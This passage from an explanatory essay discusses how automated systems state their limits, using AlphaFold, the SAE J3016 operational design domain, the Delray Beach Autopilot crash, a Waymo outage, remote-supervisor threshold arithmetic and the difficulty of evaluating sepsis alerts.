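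The AlphaFold database's stated limits are good competence statements in one respect, because a scientist can compare them with her question before downloading anything. But they don't include how often AlphaFold is wrong about mutations, and nothing enforces them. A hospital's software can check whether a blood count has arrived, but the database cannot detect that a visitor plans to use a structure to judge whether a patient's mutation is harmful, so it displays the same high score whatever the use.

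### Roads, weather and speeds

Developers of automated driving call written limits of this kind the operational design domain. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines it in standard J3016 as the conditions under which a driving automation system is specifically designed to function. These can include weather, location, time of day, and whether certain kinds of traffic or road are present. An example would be "divided highways without cross traffic, in dry weather, below 100 km/h".

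A system's design domain is only part of a competence statement. It specifies the conditions engineers designed the system for, but not how well the system performs in them, so two systems with the same design domain could have very different crash rates. It also doesn't distinguish conditions outside the domain where the system fails from those where nobody has tried it, although a cautious operator would avoid both.

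In J3016, responsibility for staying within the domain depends on the level of automation. When a person supervises while the system drives, that person decides when it is appropriate to use the system. At higher levels, the system must detect when it is about to leave its domain, then hand control back or bring the vehicle to a safe state.

A crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on March 1, 2019, showed the weakness of relying on drivers to observe a system's limits. A Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot on hit a truck crossing the highway, and the car's driver died. Tesla had not designed Autopilot for roads with cross traffic, but drivers could still switch it on there. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions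 it was designed for as a contributing factor. Tesla maintained that such limits don't apply to this kind of system because the driver determines where it is acceptable to use it.

The car could have avoided this situation without a confidence score, by using a map to check whether the road had intersections. The switch did not enforce the written limit.

Detecting unusual conditions doesn't help much if the response fails. On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out many of the city's traffic lights. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark intersections and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to go. The outage produced so many requests at once that answers were delayed.

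The earlier delivery vehicle could run into the same problem. Its rule for choosing between a detour and a call for help assumed that a remote supervisor answers within one minute, which put the break-even score at 0.95. Suppose 200 vehicles call at the same moment and 20 supervisors need a minute for each. The last vehicles wait ten minutes. If asking takes w minutes, the vehicle should ask only when

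$$20(1-s) > w,$$

where s is the calibrated score. At w = 10, the break-even score falls to 0.5. The scores might be as well calibrated as ever, but the right threshold has changed because one condition affected every vehicle together. A statement such as "when traffic lights fail across a district, expect many vehicles to need help at once" would have been useful to whoever decided how many supervisors to employ. Individual scores, even perfect ones, don't reveal whether failures will come one at a time or all on the same evening.

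### The missing comparison groups

The Delray Beach crash shows that a driver could use Autopilot outside its design domain and that the car did not prevent it. How much safer a lockout would have made drivers as a group can't be estimated from this crash, since some would have steered more attentively without Autopilot and others might have crashed anyway. Estimating that would require crash rates per mile for similar cars on similar roads, with and without a lockout. A count of crashes outside the design domain isn't enough, because it also depends on how much people drive there.

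Even the accuracy figures for sepsis alerts are hard to interpret once the model is in use. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if clinicians had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, so it can help create the diagnosis that later counts as a correct prediction. They found that sepsis rates stayed close to past levels after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. All four systems had already used the first version's alerts, so the study compares two models rather than comparing the new one with no model. It wasn't designed to find out whether fewer patients died.

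Successful treatment can distort the figures in the other direction. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 30 percent risk of organ failure if untreated, and staff respond by treating them early. If this prevents 10 of the 30 expected cases, only 20 patients develop organ failure and the model looks overconfident. If an engineer then lowered the scores to 20 percent, staff might treat fewer such patients. The underlying problem, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, is that nobody observes what would have happened to the same patients without the intervention.

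A randomized trial can avoid this problem. In a 2022 trial cited by Wong and colleagues, an emergency department showed staff sepsis warnings for some patients and not for others, and the first group received antibiotics sooner. The same design could compare a score alone with a score plus a written statement of where the model is weak.
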